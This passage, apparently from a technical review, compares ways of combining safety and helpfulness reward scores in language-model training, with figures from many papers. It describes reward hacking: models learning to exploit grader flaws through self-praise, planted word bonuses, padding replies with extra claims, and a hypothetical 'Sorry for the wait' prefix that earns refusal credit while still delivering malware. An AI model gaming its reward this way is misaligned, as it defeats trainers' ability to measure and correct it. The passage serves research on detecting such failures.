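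These exponents give quality more influence than safety, which is surprising for a safety method. A separate rule reduces the risk by setting the reward to zero if any critical safety score, such as the one for violent content, falls below a threshold such as 0.8. The exponents therefore only rank the replies that pass.

Orme and colleagues chose the exponents by trial on one small model. With $\alpha=0.6$, the performance score was 0.813 for $\beta=1$, fell to 0.716 for $\beta=2$, and reached its highest value of 0.833 for $\beta=10$. This uneven pattern may be mostly noise. The performance score is also the reward itself, which depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the comparison may not be fair. Fitting the exponents to ranked replies would at least provide a fixed target. The logarithm of the reward is a weighted sum of $\ln q$ and $\ln s$, so the methods that fit ordinary weights could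 also fit these exponents.

SafeCtrl-RL also uses its reward to train a separate agent rather than the language model. The agent chooses among eleven ways of revising the model's instructions, so the results can't show how a product affects a language model trained on it directly.

### Transforming the scores before adding them

Reward model scores can be negative and have no natural zero, so multiplying them makes little sense. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, first compare each score with that of a reference reply that is good enough, then apply a logarithm:

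$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(r_i-r_i^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that a person would prefer the reply to the reference on quality $i$. $R$ is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, which equals the logarithm of their product. If the judgments of the separate qualities are independent, that product is the probability that the reply beats the reference on every quality.

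In the paper's example, one reply has a 90 percent chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities, and another has a 45 percent chance on one quality and 99 percent on the other.

| | Balanced reply | Lopsided reply |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores relative to the reference | 2.20 and 2.20 | −0.20 and 4.60 |
| Sum of the raw scores | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Chance of beating the reference on both | 81% | 45% |
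| Sum of the transformed scores | −0.21 | −0.81 |

The raw sum can't separate the replies, because an excellent score on one quality makes up for a poor one on the other. After the transformation, the balanced reply scores clearly higher. The logarithm also limits how much a model can gain from raising a score that is already high. Raising a reply's chance of beating the reference from 99 to 99.9 percent adds 2.3 points to a raw score, but only about 0.01 to the transformed one. Exploiting the reward model's mistakes at the top of its range therefore increases the reward less. For example, models trained on a raw harmlessness score often told users to consult a doctor or lawyer, and the transformation made this much less common.

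Wang and colleagues trained small PaLM 2 models to be both helpful and harmless. The transformed sum did better than the raw sum at any of the nine weights they tried. This is the most direct evidence that the formula can matter more than the weights. However, the test favored the transformation, because a reply counted as a success only if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities, which is almost exactly what the transformed reward measures.

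The designer still has to choose the references, which affect the balance between scores as weights would. If the reference for harmlessness is low, most replies soon beat it, and training concentrates on helpfulness. In the reinforcement learning experiment, the best raw sum had a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness. Wang and colleagues then raised the helpfulness reference from the starting model's median to its 75th percentile, so a search over weights had guided their choice. They note that other references might work better. A natural next step would be to combine the better formula with the fitters' approach by fitting the references to ranked replies.

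### One judge for the whole policy

Written policies contain exceptions, and their clauses often depend on each other. For instance, OpenAI's simplified policy allows a story in which the main character dies by suicide but not advice about methods. A designer can try to cover such cases with more scores, or have a capable model read the policy and judge the reply. Using a judge requires no propositions, synthetic rankings or fitted weights. If the policy changes, the designer edits the text that the judge reads.

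Deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method for its o-series models, uses a single judge twice. First, a model trained to be helpful, but not yet trained for safety, answers safety-related prompts with the relevant part of the safety policy in its instructions. The judge, which also has the policy, filters the model's reasoning and answers, and the model learns to imitate what passes, without the policy in its instructions. The same judge then scores the model's new replies during reinforcement learning.

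OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and at answering harmless requests. It also says that deliberative alignment can define the boundary between complying and refusing in more detail than earlier methods. But the announcement has no comparison between the judge and a composition of separate scores. o1 also learned the text of the policy and could reason about it before answering, which may explain much of the improvement.

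With a single judge, nobody can tell how much each clause counts, and the judge may penalize lecturing lightly in one reply and heavily in another. Designers can check its verdicts against human labels, as Mu and colleagues did for their grader, but a wrong overall score doesn't show which clause the judge misapplied. When a grader answers a separate question about apologies, a wrong answer shows that it misjudged the apology.

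*On Deliberative Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to using the model "as the judge of its own outputs". If the judge and the trained model share a blind spot, training will reward the resulting mistakes. The same objection applies to the graders in rule-based rewards and the judges in SAFE-PRO, so it supports using a judge from a different model family rather than fitting weights.

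Language models may no longer be more accurate on narrow questions than when rating a reply against a whole policy. Supporters of fitted weights can also cite Mu and colleagues at OpenAI, who observed this advantage, but they give no figures for it and the observation dates from 2024 or earlier. In their results, accuracy on narrow questions rose from 44 percent with the smallest grader to 94 percent with the largest, so judging against a whole policy has probably improved with better models too.

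A judge's scores can also be too coarse. When Li and colleagues, who built the Rule Adapter, asked Llama 3 70B to rate from 0 to 1 how well a reply followed a rule, it mostly answered 0, 0.5 or 1. If a judge gives all eight replies in a GRPO group the same score, the model being trained learns nothing from them. Li and colleagues solved this by asking a yes-or-no question and using the probabilities of the two answers. Designers could do the same with a question about the whole policy.

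Sun and colleagues argue that a single safety score is also easier to exploit. A reasoning model can write out harmful details while it thinks and then refuse in its final answer, and one score for the whole output may not penalize this enough. They therefore give separate scores to the reasoning, the absence of harmful content, the consistency between reasoning and answer, and the usefulness of the answer. This is plausible for models whose reasoning users can see, but a single judge with clear instructions could check for the same fault.

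Even a perfect safety judge wouldn't remove the need for a composition. OpenAI says the judge in deliberative alignment provides an "additional reward signal", so its score supplements other rewards, but the announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI combines them. Safe-completions, the successor to deliberative alignment, combines two separate scores.

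## Whether fitted weights beat simple ones

Fitting weights is worthwhile only if it produces better rewards than weights a designer could quickly pick by hand. Psychologists faced the same question decades ago when they used weighted sums to predict how students or patients would fare, and their findings counted against fitting.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a test on 111 psychology students at the University of Oregon. It used an exam score, an undergraduate grade average and the selectivity of each student's college to predict how teachers would later rate the student. Weights fitted to half of the students gave predictions that correlated at 0.38 with the ratings of the other half. Equal weights did better, at 0.48. The admissions committee's judgments correlated at 0.19, though that figure comes from 23 students.

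### Why rough weights often work

Dawes argues that people do the important work before anyone chooses a weight, by deciding what to measure and knowing whether a higher score on each measure should raise or lower the prediction. One example predicts marital happiness by subtracting how often a couple argues from how often they make love. Only two of 30 happy couples argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. The weights are 1 and −1, and swapping their signs would reverse the prediction.

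Fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the data. Dawes estimated that they may need 15 to 20 observations per score to outperform equal weights on new cases. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, had already proved that under very general conditions, equal weights lose almost no accuracy even on the data used to fit the weights.

It helps that scores usually overlap. Suppose two scores vary equally widely and have a correlation of $\rho$. One designer adds them with equal weights, and another gives the first score three times the weight of the second. The correlation between the two totals is then

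$$2\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{5+3\rho}}$$

If the scores also follow a normal distribution, one can work out how often the two totals rank a random pair of replies differently:

| Correlation between the scores | Correlation between the totals | Pairs ranked differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 8% |
| 0 | 0.89 | 15% |
| −0.6 | 0.71 | 25% |
| −0.9 | 0.42 | 36% |

Tripling a weight changes about one ranking in 13 when the scores mostly agree, but it can change more than a third of rankings when they conflict. Helpfulness and harmlessness are likely to conflict on dangerous requests, where more help usually means more harm, so results about students may not apply to such requests.

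Weights can also be taken directly from performance scores, a middle option between equal weights and full optimisation. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulates forecasts that combine eight experts, weighted by how well they answered 20 test questions. Weights taken directly from the experts' scores reduced the error on new questions by 13 to 19 percent compared with equal weights. Optimised weights gave little or no improvement and put nearly all the weight on one or two experts.

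### Safety rules that mostly agree

ENCORE is one such compromise, giving less weight to rules whose ratings are more scattered. Li and colleagues compared it with other weightings of the same ten safety scores on the 740 safety pairs in RewardBench. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, and its last column is calculated from the results for each subset.

| Weights | All 740 pairs | Do Not Answer (136 pairs) | Other 604 pairs |
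|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three draws | 84.2 | 81.6 | 84.7 |
| Equal | 85.5 | 79.4 | 86.9 |
| Trained gate | 86.0 | 77.2 | 88.1 |
| ENCORE | 88.5 | 91.9 | 87.7 |

Random weights scored within 1.3 points of equal weights, much as Dawes would have predicted. The trained gate, which has far more parameters to fit than a set of ten weights, ranked only four more pairs correctly than equal weights did.

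ENCORE ranked 22 more pairs correctly than equal weights did, but 17 of those were Do Not Answer questions, which a model should refuse. On the other 604 pairs, ENCORE ranked only five more correctly, and the gate did slightly better than ENCORE. A large advantage on one kind of question is weak evidence that ENCORE's way of setting weights works in general.

The choice of rules again mattered more than their exact weights, and equal weights were enough to get more than half of the gain. When Li and colleagues averaged only the five rules with the lowest entropy, the score was 87.3, compared with 84.3 for five rules picked at random.

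A second test, with a different starting model, is harder to interpret. Random weights scored 80.6 and equal weights only 77.7, so equal weights aren't always a safe default. ENCORE's reported score was 83.1, but the subset results printed beside it average 87.3 and are identical to those for the five-rule version in the first test, so at least one of these figures must be a mistake.

With equal weights, the second model also picked the right reply in only 42.0 percent of the XSTest pairs where the right reply was an answer, which is worse than guessing. Even with the best weights in the first test, the figure was 73.6 percent. None of the ten rules penalizes a needless refusal, so changing the weights may reduce the bias toward refusing but can't make up for the missing penalty.

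In the same comparison, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, each used as a single judge, scored 80.8 and 81.6, both below equal weights. However, the ten-score model started from a reward model that had already learned from comparisons, while the judges had no such training. Both judges are also now old.

Li and colleagues also mistakenly list OpenAI's rule-based rewards among methods with uniform weights. OpenAI fits the weights, so the equal-weight result doesn't show how well that method performs.

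### Scores on different scales

Equal weights worked in Oregon only because Dawes first put the numbers on a common scale. Serious applicants had exam scores between about 500 and 800 and grade averages between 3.0 and 4.0. Adding the raw numbers puts an applicant with 750 and 3.3 far ahead of one with 680 and 3.7, 753.3 to 683.7, because the grades hardly count. Rescaling each range to run from 0 to 1 puts the second applicant ahead, 1.30 to 1.13.

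Rule-based rewards have this problem because they add rule scores to the score from a reward model, whose scale is arbitrary. Mu and colleagues tested how much fitting helps by replacing the fitted weights with hand-set ones in their medium-sized model. An ideal reply scored 1, an acceptable reply with flaws in style scored ⅓, an unacceptable or illogical reply scored −⅓, and a reply with disallowed content scored −1. A second version multiplied all these weights by ten.

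| Weights | Replies without disallowed content | Requests answered when they should be | F1 | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 94.1 | 76.7% |
| Hand-set, −1 to 1 | 96.2% | 90.3% | 93.1 | 2.9% |
| Hand-set, −10 to 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 92.9 | 67.5% |

The paper's table of these results appears to have the headings for safety and over-refusal swapped. As printed, the table would mean that a quarter of the replies from the model trained on human safety data contain disallowed content, and that this model almost never over-refuses. The rest of the paper reports the opposite, so the table above switches the headings back.

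The F1 scores show no clear winner, since they differ by about one point and each has a standard error of 0.8 or 0.9. With fitted weights, the model answered more of the requests it should have answered but was slightly less safe. A developer who considers a point of safety worth more than about 1.5 points of answered requests would prefer the hand-set version with larger weights to the fitted one. A developer who considers it worth more than two points would prefer either hand-set version to the fitted one.

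The scale of the weights affected refusal style. Both hand-set versions have the same proportions, but the share of ideal refusals rose from 2.9 to 67.5 percent when the weights were ten times larger. With the smaller weights, an ideal refusal scored only two thirds of a point more than one with flaws in style, and the helpfulness score could easily outweigh that difference. The model trained for helpfulness alone never produced the ideal style.

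It is less obvious why larger weights led to more over-refusal, since they also increase the penalty for it. Wrong labels may be part of the reason. About a tenth of the hard-refusal prompts have a disputed label, and on those the larger weights reward refusing ten times as strongly.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The fitted reward used around 20 features, while the hand-set ones used only the five class scores, so the extra features may explain some of the difference. Mu and colleagues also tried only two sizes of hand-set weights, and weights between −3 and 3 might have done better than either. The checkpoints for each figure appear to come from a single training run, so the standard errors don't show how much results would vary between runs. However, the same grader provided the training scores for all three versions and measured the results, so its errors probably don't favor any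 one version much.

The paper's table also lists a run called "FixedOpt", which is never explained in the text. Its F1 of 89.5 is well below those of the other runs, though 86.3 percent of its refusals had the ideal style. Because the researchers don't say how they chose its weights, the run should not count as evidence in favor of fitting.

One of Dawes's reasons for preferring equal weights was a shortage of data, which hardly applies here. By the rule of 15 to 20 observations per score, 20 features need at most 400 observations, and OpenAI had about 27,000 synthetic replies. Fitting also gives a workable scale in a couple of minutes. I think this convenience is a better argument for fitting than the one-point lead in F1.

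### Scores in conflict

Dai and colleagues compared a moving weight with fixed ones for balancing helpfulness against harm, which often rise together. For the fixed weights, they trained models on $R-\nu C$, the helpfulness score minus the weighted harm score, with $\nu$ set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 then compared each model's replies with those of the starting model, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

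The results, which the paper plots as win rates, depended heavily on the weight. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5, 10 and 100 did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 came closest to Safe RLHF but still improved the model less. So when scores conflict, not every reasonable weight will work. Training with the multiplier reached a good balance in one run, while the search over fixed weights took seven.

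It is less certain that a moving weight beats the best fixed one. If training found the ideal solution, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value would produce the same model, so any advantage must come from how the weight changes during training. For example, a high weight early on might remove harmful behavior, and a lower one later might let the model become more helpful. Dai and colleagues explain the result similarly, saying that a lower multiplier late in training keeps the training from pushing harmlessness too far.

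The seven fixed weights tested did not include intermediate values such as 1.3 or 1.5. The size of the reward may also have differed, because the formula for the fixed weights lacks Safe RLHF's division by $1+\lambda$. If the experiment followed this formula as written, the combined signal was larger relative to the KL penalty than it would have been with the division, by a factor of three at a weight of 2 and about a hundred at a weight of 100. Some of the extreme results could then reflect a weak KL penalty as much as a bad balance.

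A fairer test would fix the multiplier at its final value from the first training step, keep the same division, and have both people and GPT-4 judge the replies. The same doubt applies to AMRP's lead over static weights in mathematics, because the researchers tried only one set of hand-set weights that favored accuracy.

### Scores that change direction

Dawes's argument for simple weights assumes that a higher value of each score predicts a better outcome whatever the other scores are, as a higher exam score does for any applicant. Many safety scores don't meet this condition. For example, a model should refuse a request for malware but answer a question about baseball. If half of the prompts call for a refusal and half don't, a fixed weight on refusing, whether positive or negative, pushes in the wrong direction on half of them.

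A gate like ArmoRM's can't fully solve this for a single refusal score, because its weights are never negative. It could reduce the score's weight to almost zero on harmless prompts, but it couldn't penalize refusals.

OpenAI's hand-set weights were the same for every prompt, but they avoided the problem because the definitions of the classes varied with the prompt. A plain refusal counts as ideal on a malware request and as unacceptable on a harmless one, so rewarding "ideal" responses always favors the right behavior. The researchers had built this distinction into the rules for each response type, which probably explains why such crude weights performed almost as well as fitted ones.

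Whether a higher score is better can also depend on the rest of the reply. SAVeR², from November 2026, includes a score for whether the answer is consistent with the reasoning. Consistency is good when a reply recognises a harmful request and declines it, but worth nothing when a reply plans to help with a crime and then does so.

Sun and colleagues varied the weights on three of the method's four safety scores: the absence of harmful content, consistency and usefulness. They kept the weight on the fourth, for recognising the danger while reasoning, at 1. Ratios such as 1:4:1 and 1:1:4 made training unstable and the final results worse. With equal weights, training was stable and safety was best on two public test sets, WildJailbreak and StrongReject.

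The paper doesn't explain the instability, but a high weight on consistency could cause trouble. For example, it could score a reply that is harmful throughout but perfectly consistent above one that recognises the danger but gives a curt refusal that follows poorly from its reasoning.

| Score | Harmful, consistent reply | Curt refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the danger | 0 | 1 |
| No harmful content | 0 | 0.5 |
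| Consistency | 1 | 0.4 |
| Usefulness | 0 | 0 |
| Total with equal weights | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Total with consistency counted four times | 4.0 | 3.1 |

The refusal gets half a point for the absence of harmful content because the graders are told to give a full point only to safe replies that are also useful. It still clearly beats the harmful reply when the weights are equal, but with the heavier weight on consistency, training would favor the harmful reply. GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, so the larger total isn't a problem in itself.

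The sweep by Sun and colleagues supports equal weights only for scores like theirs, which all run from 0 to 1. They tested only hand-set weights. Weights fitted to correctly ranked replies might also have avoided the bad ratios.

Leaving out a score has sometimes done more damage than the choice of weights usually does. When Sun and colleagues removed the harmful content score from a 7B model's reward, the model's rate of resisting WildJailbreak prompts fell from 98.4 to 66.4 percent. Removing the consistency score instead lowered it only to 93.2 percent.

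Even a score that always points the right way can need a carefully chosen weight if it measures something rare. Suppose one reply in 100 contains disallowed content. Only about 2 percent of random pairs contain exactly one such reply, so a designer could drop the score and leave at least 98 percent of the rankings unchanged. By Dawes's standard of average accuracy, the weight would hardly matter, but without the score the reward could no longer penalize the most serious violations.

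## Whether a fitted reward holds up when a model is trained against it

Developers usually fit the weights to stored replies, such as OpenAI's 27,000 synthetic ones. A good fit shows that the reward ranks replies of that kind correctly. Reinforcement learning then changes which replies the model writes, favoring those with the highest reward, including any that get a higher reward than they should.

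Training can make a rare flaw common if the reward favors it. Suppose one reply in 1,000 has a flaw that the grader misses, and the reward scores such replies one point higher than sound ones. This would hardly affect the error rate on stored replies. But in the ideal solution to training with a KL penalty, a one-point advantage multiplies a reply's relative probability by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, and the flawed replies go from 0.1 percent of replies to about 96 percent. Real training usually stops well before the ideal solution, but it moves in that direction.

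### How a fit can hide a weak grader

Mu and colleagues tried graders of four sizes in their rule-based rewards. For each size, they measured how often the grader judged propositions correctly and how often the fitted reward ranked an inferior reply above the ideal one:

| Grader | Correct judgments | Ranking errors, hard refusals | Ranking errors, soft refusals | Ranking errors, requests to answer |
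|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The smallest grader did worse than chance on yes-or-no questions, but the reward built on it got about 95 percent of the hard-refusal comparisons right. The results for single propositions suggest how this happened. The smallest grader was right 7.4 percent of the time on whether a reply contains disallowed content, and the next smallest was right 92.5 percent of the time. On whether a reply states an inability to comply, the figures were 5.6 and 94.4 percent. Each pair adds up to almost 100 percent, as it would if one grader always answered yes and the other always answered no.

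Both graders may have detected little, but the fit uses the probability of a yes instead of the answer itself. A grader that always answers yes can still give some replies a slightly higher probability of yes than others. The fit can turn that small difference into a correct ranking by giving it a large weight, or a negative one if the difference is in the wrong direction.

The earlier malware example shows how training can exploit a fitted weight. The reward model gives the refusal 0.2 and the program 1.4. Suppose a weak grader gives "states an inability to comply" a probability of 0.8 for any reply that starts with "Sorry" and 0.6 for any other. A weight of 11 then produces totals of 9.0 for the refusal and 8.0 for the program, which differ by exactly the required margin. Now suppose the model being trained writes "Sorry for the wait", followed by the program. If the reward model still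 gives the program 1.4, the total is 10.2, which is higher than the total for the ideal refusal. The large weight also magnifies the grader's random errors, so an error of 0.1 in its probability changes the reward by 1.1 points.

Mu and colleagues then trained medium-sized models with each grader. Safety stayed about the same, and over-refusal fell as the grader grew, much as expected from the ranking errors. Refusal style, however, was good with the smallest graders, got worse as the grader improved, and recovered with the largest. Their explanation is that weak graders mainly encourage refusing, so the model learns to refuse well, while with a somewhat better grader it learns to refuse less often, but the grader can't yet enforce the right style. Ranking errors on hard refusals had fallen with every increase in grader size, so the test on stored replies did not predict the decline in style.

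A more accurate grader can even produce a worse model. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built judges from Qwen3 models of four sizes and trained the same 4B model against each. On stored replies, the judges' agreement with GPT-4o's labels rose steadily with size:

| Judge | Agreement on stored replies (macro-F1) | Score of the trained model |
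|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The 8B judge was the most accurate, but training against it produced the worst model. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger judges gave too many replies extreme scores, which left GRPO few differences to learn from. The experiment covers only one trained model and one set of science questions, but it is a good reason to try a grader in a short training run before relying on its accuracy.

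### When refusing scored almost as high as answering

A gap in the stored replies can do even more damage than a weak grader. Such a gap caused OpenAI's first model trained on human safety data to refuse every harmless request in the evaluation. The instructions called for a diverse set of replies to each prompt but didn't specify how often the replies to a harmless prompt should include a refusal, which annotators would rank low. Only a third of the harmless prompts had one. Across the data, refusals therefore appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones.

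The resulting reward model gave refusing a harmless request almost as high a score as helping with it, even though safety comparisons made up only about 1 percent of its training data.

Mu and colleagues say that the nearly equal scores made the reward easier to exploit. To illustrate why with made-up numbers, suppose refusing lowers the reward by 0.1 points on a harmless request and raises it by 3 points on a forbidden one. A model that can't tell which kind it has received gets a higher average reward by refusing whenever the chance of a forbidden request is above about 3 percent. If refusing a harmless request lowered the reward by 2 points, the threshold would be 40 percent.

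The researchers repaired the data by replacing one imperfect reply to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. They argue that rule-based rewards avoid the problem by not first turning the instructions into comparisons for a reward model. If the trained model refuses a harmless request, the rules penalize that reply directly, even if such refusals were rare in the stored data.

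This advantage has limits. The grader can apply a proposition to any new reply, but the proposition's weight was fitted to stored replies. If the synthetic replies to harmless requests had included no refusals, no pair would have required a penalty for refusing. OpenAI could avoid this gap more easily than with annotators because it specified which faults to generate, but someone still had to think of each fault. The penalty also applies only if the grader detects the refusal and the classifier classifies the request as harmless. Over-refusal was worse with smaller graders, even with the same rules and synthetic replies.

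### More reward and worse replies

Accurate scores can also stop being useful if training pushes them too far. The reward keeps rising, but the replies eventually get worse, which is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. The gold-standard model labelled the data for a second reward model, so they could train against the second model and track how the gold-standard model scored the results.

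In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) extended the question to rewards with several parts. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations, using a reward made from two scores. One score measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human judgment, they used the average of several other measures of text quality and diversity.

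Training on either score alone first raised quality and then lowered it. The paper calls the score value at which quality starts to fall the proxy point. A surface fitted to quality against both scores together peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate proxy points, because the scores are correlated and raising one affects the other. A designer therefore can't assume that proxy points found by testing each score separately will hold for the combination.

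A weighted sum with fixed positive weights rewards every increase in a score, even past its proxy point. Moskovitz and colleagues instead made staying close to the starting model the main goal and used Lagrange multipliers to keep each score at its proxy point. In the version with the best results at the end of training, a score's weight is positive below its target and can become negative above it.

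That version produced better replies than fixed weights chosen from ten trial runs, and it held up better when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10 percent too low made quality level off early, and setting them 10 percent too high led to over-optimisation again. Targets from the joint surface also worked better than the separately measured ones.

Safe RLHF uses a multiplier only to limit harm. It puts no ceiling on the helpfulness score, so a model can meet the harm limit and still over-optimise helpfulness. Setting a ceiling would require a trusted measure of quality during training, which Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness of their own method. They found a way to search for the targets within a single run, but the search still needs that measure. The evidence also comes from just two automatic scores and a very small model.

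### What models have learned to exploit

Recent experiments with rubrics show the same problem in larger models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model on medical and science questions and had three frontier models regrade its replies. At each checkpoint, they calculated the share of criteria with newly earned credit that all three judges rejected.

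With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the share of new credit that was undeserved rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. On stored medical replies from the untrained model, the same grader had given undeserved credit in only 10.3 percent of its judgments. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because it covers all judgments and they cover only new credit, but the test on stored replies was a poor guide to what would happen in training.

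With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. This grader made about a seventh as many such mistakes, but they were of the same kinds. In about a third of cases, the grader accepted a reply that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. This supports OpenAI's decision to break its policy into narrow propositions.

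*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) used two judges to score an 8B model during training. On a medical test set, the score from GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied the training reward, rose to 72 percent. The score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A difference in strictness could explain part of the gap between the judges, but a constant difference wouldn't make one score fall while the other rises.

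Their remedy is to leave out a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step, so the model can't rely on any single one. On average, this leaves the balance between criteria unchanged. Leaving out half of them raised the late-training score from the stronger judge by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. This slowed the decline, but the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. POW3R, an alternative that gives more weight to criteria that vary between replies, did worse than ordinary training. In a safety reward, designers would probably have to keep the most serious criteria in every step, because a step that left out the criterion on disallowed content could reward a harmful reply.

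A real judge has many flaws, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one flaw at a time. They took an ordinary judge's score and added a bonus of 0.5 if a reply had some irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. A 4B model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare for the model to discover in time.

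On a medical benchmark, training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus for self-praise, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus. On instruction-following tasks, exploitation began around step 116 for favored words, step 301 for a special format and step 478 for self-praise. It began earlier for features that were more common in good replies at the start of training.

That pattern is a problem for fitted weights because a feature that often accompanies good stored replies tends to get a positive weight, even if it isn't what makes them good. In rule-based rewards, this can happen with the "weight only" propositions.

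Self-praise also occurs without anyone planting it. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a reply that calls its own advice "the most relevant", a claim that often persuades the grader. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes regrading replies that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. When the judge was told not to reward such claims alone, the mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The second grading may have been stricter in other ways too, so the claims may not account for the whole drop.

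Even an accurate grader can't penalize a flaw the rubric doesn't cover. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger training grader, the three frontier judges preferred the trained model's reply on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's reply on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 percent of the rubric weight rewarded replies for including something, so the model learned to write longer replies with more claims, including more false ones.

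Reweighting might help if some of the remaining criteria penalized false or unnecessary content, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this. Rule-based rewards have some protection because the helpfulness reward model still scores the whole reply, although training can over-optimise that score too. Scores that are each sound can also lead to reward hacking when a designer adds them up, as in the earlier mathematics example. *MO-GRPO* (2025) attributes one form of this hacking to GRPO's bias toward scores with high variance.

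### Testing a model with its own grader

A developer who tests the trained model with the same grader that was used in training may miss all of these failures. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, that test would have shown steady improvement long after the stronger judge's score had peaked.

OpenAI's automatic evaluation reuses the propositions from the reward, so a reply that fools the grader in training can fool it again in the test. Mu and colleagues kept training prompts out of the test and used simple yes-or-no definitions instead of the fitted weights. These definitions keep errors in the weights out of the results, but they still depend on the grader. Mu and colleagues also point to the grader's high accuracy on their hand-labelled replies. However, they had tuned its instructions and thresholds on those replies, which were synthetic, so this accuracy is weak evidence of how well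 it grades replies that a model has learned to write for a high reward.

The outside checks are more convincing. On the harmless XSTest prompts, the rule-based model's answer rate was the same whether measured with GPT-4 or with the propositions. The safety results agree less well. On unsafe WildChat prompts, the improvement over the helpful-only model was 22 points when measured with OpenAI's moderation model, which is closer to the propositions' figure than to Llama Guard's much smaller one. But the moderation model had helped to filter the synthetic replies, so the two largest gains come from tools that played a part in training.

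*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a stricter separation between training and evaluation. The developers trained models with Qwen3Guard but evaluated their safety with a large Qwen3 model and WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, to avoid rewarding a model for exploiting the metric it was trained on. The Qwen3 judge might share some of Qwen3Guard's blind spots, so WildGuard is the more independent check.

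Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o both to label the judges' training data and to score the final models, so they added a blind human comparison. People preferred the best trained model's reply to the starting model's in 72 of 100 cases. This confirms that training helped, but it doesn't check the ranking of the four judges.

### What adapts during training and what needs refitting

Some methods change their weights while the model trains, and others keep them until someone fits them again:

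| Method | What changes during training | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based rewards | Nothing | Weights, grader and reward model |
| ArmoRM's gate | Weights differ by prompt, but the gate learns nothing new | Gate and the 19 scores |
| ENCORE | Nothing | Weights and the model that rates the rules |
| Safe RLHF | Weight on harm | Cost model and reward model |
| AMRP | Weights on all scores | The procedures that produce the scores |
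| RRT | Estimated difficulty and discrimination of criteria | Grader and rubric |
| RAR² | Which criteria count for a group of replies | Grader and the criteria's own weights |

Methods that adapt their weights respond only to the scores they receive. Suppose the limit on average cost is −3 and the model learns to produce a kind of harmful reply that the cost model scores at −5. As these replies become more common, average cost falls below the limit, and the multiplier lowers the weight on harm while real harm increases. Safe RLHF reduces this risk by training a new cost model in each round.

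Developers can also change the criteria. Rezaei and colleagues propose comparing the current model's replies with those of an earlier or reference version during training. A language model turns the differences into new criteria and assigns their weights. This improved results by up to 8 percent over a fixed rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training starts, and the two approaches could be combined.

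Refitting on the model's latest replies seems an obvious solution, but it can make a grader worse. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider replies that must meet two requirements and a checker that tests for only one of them. A common way to test the checker is to calculate how often it scores a random successful reply above a random failed one, counting ties as half. This measure is called the AUC. For a perfect checker,

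$$\text{AUC}=1-\frac{q}{2}$$

where $q$ is the share of failed replies that already meet the checked requirement and fail only the other one. As the model masters the checked requirement, $q$ approaches 1, and the perfect checker's AUC approaches 0.5, the same as guessing. In one experiment, it fell from 0.833 to 0.515, although the checker had never made a mistake.

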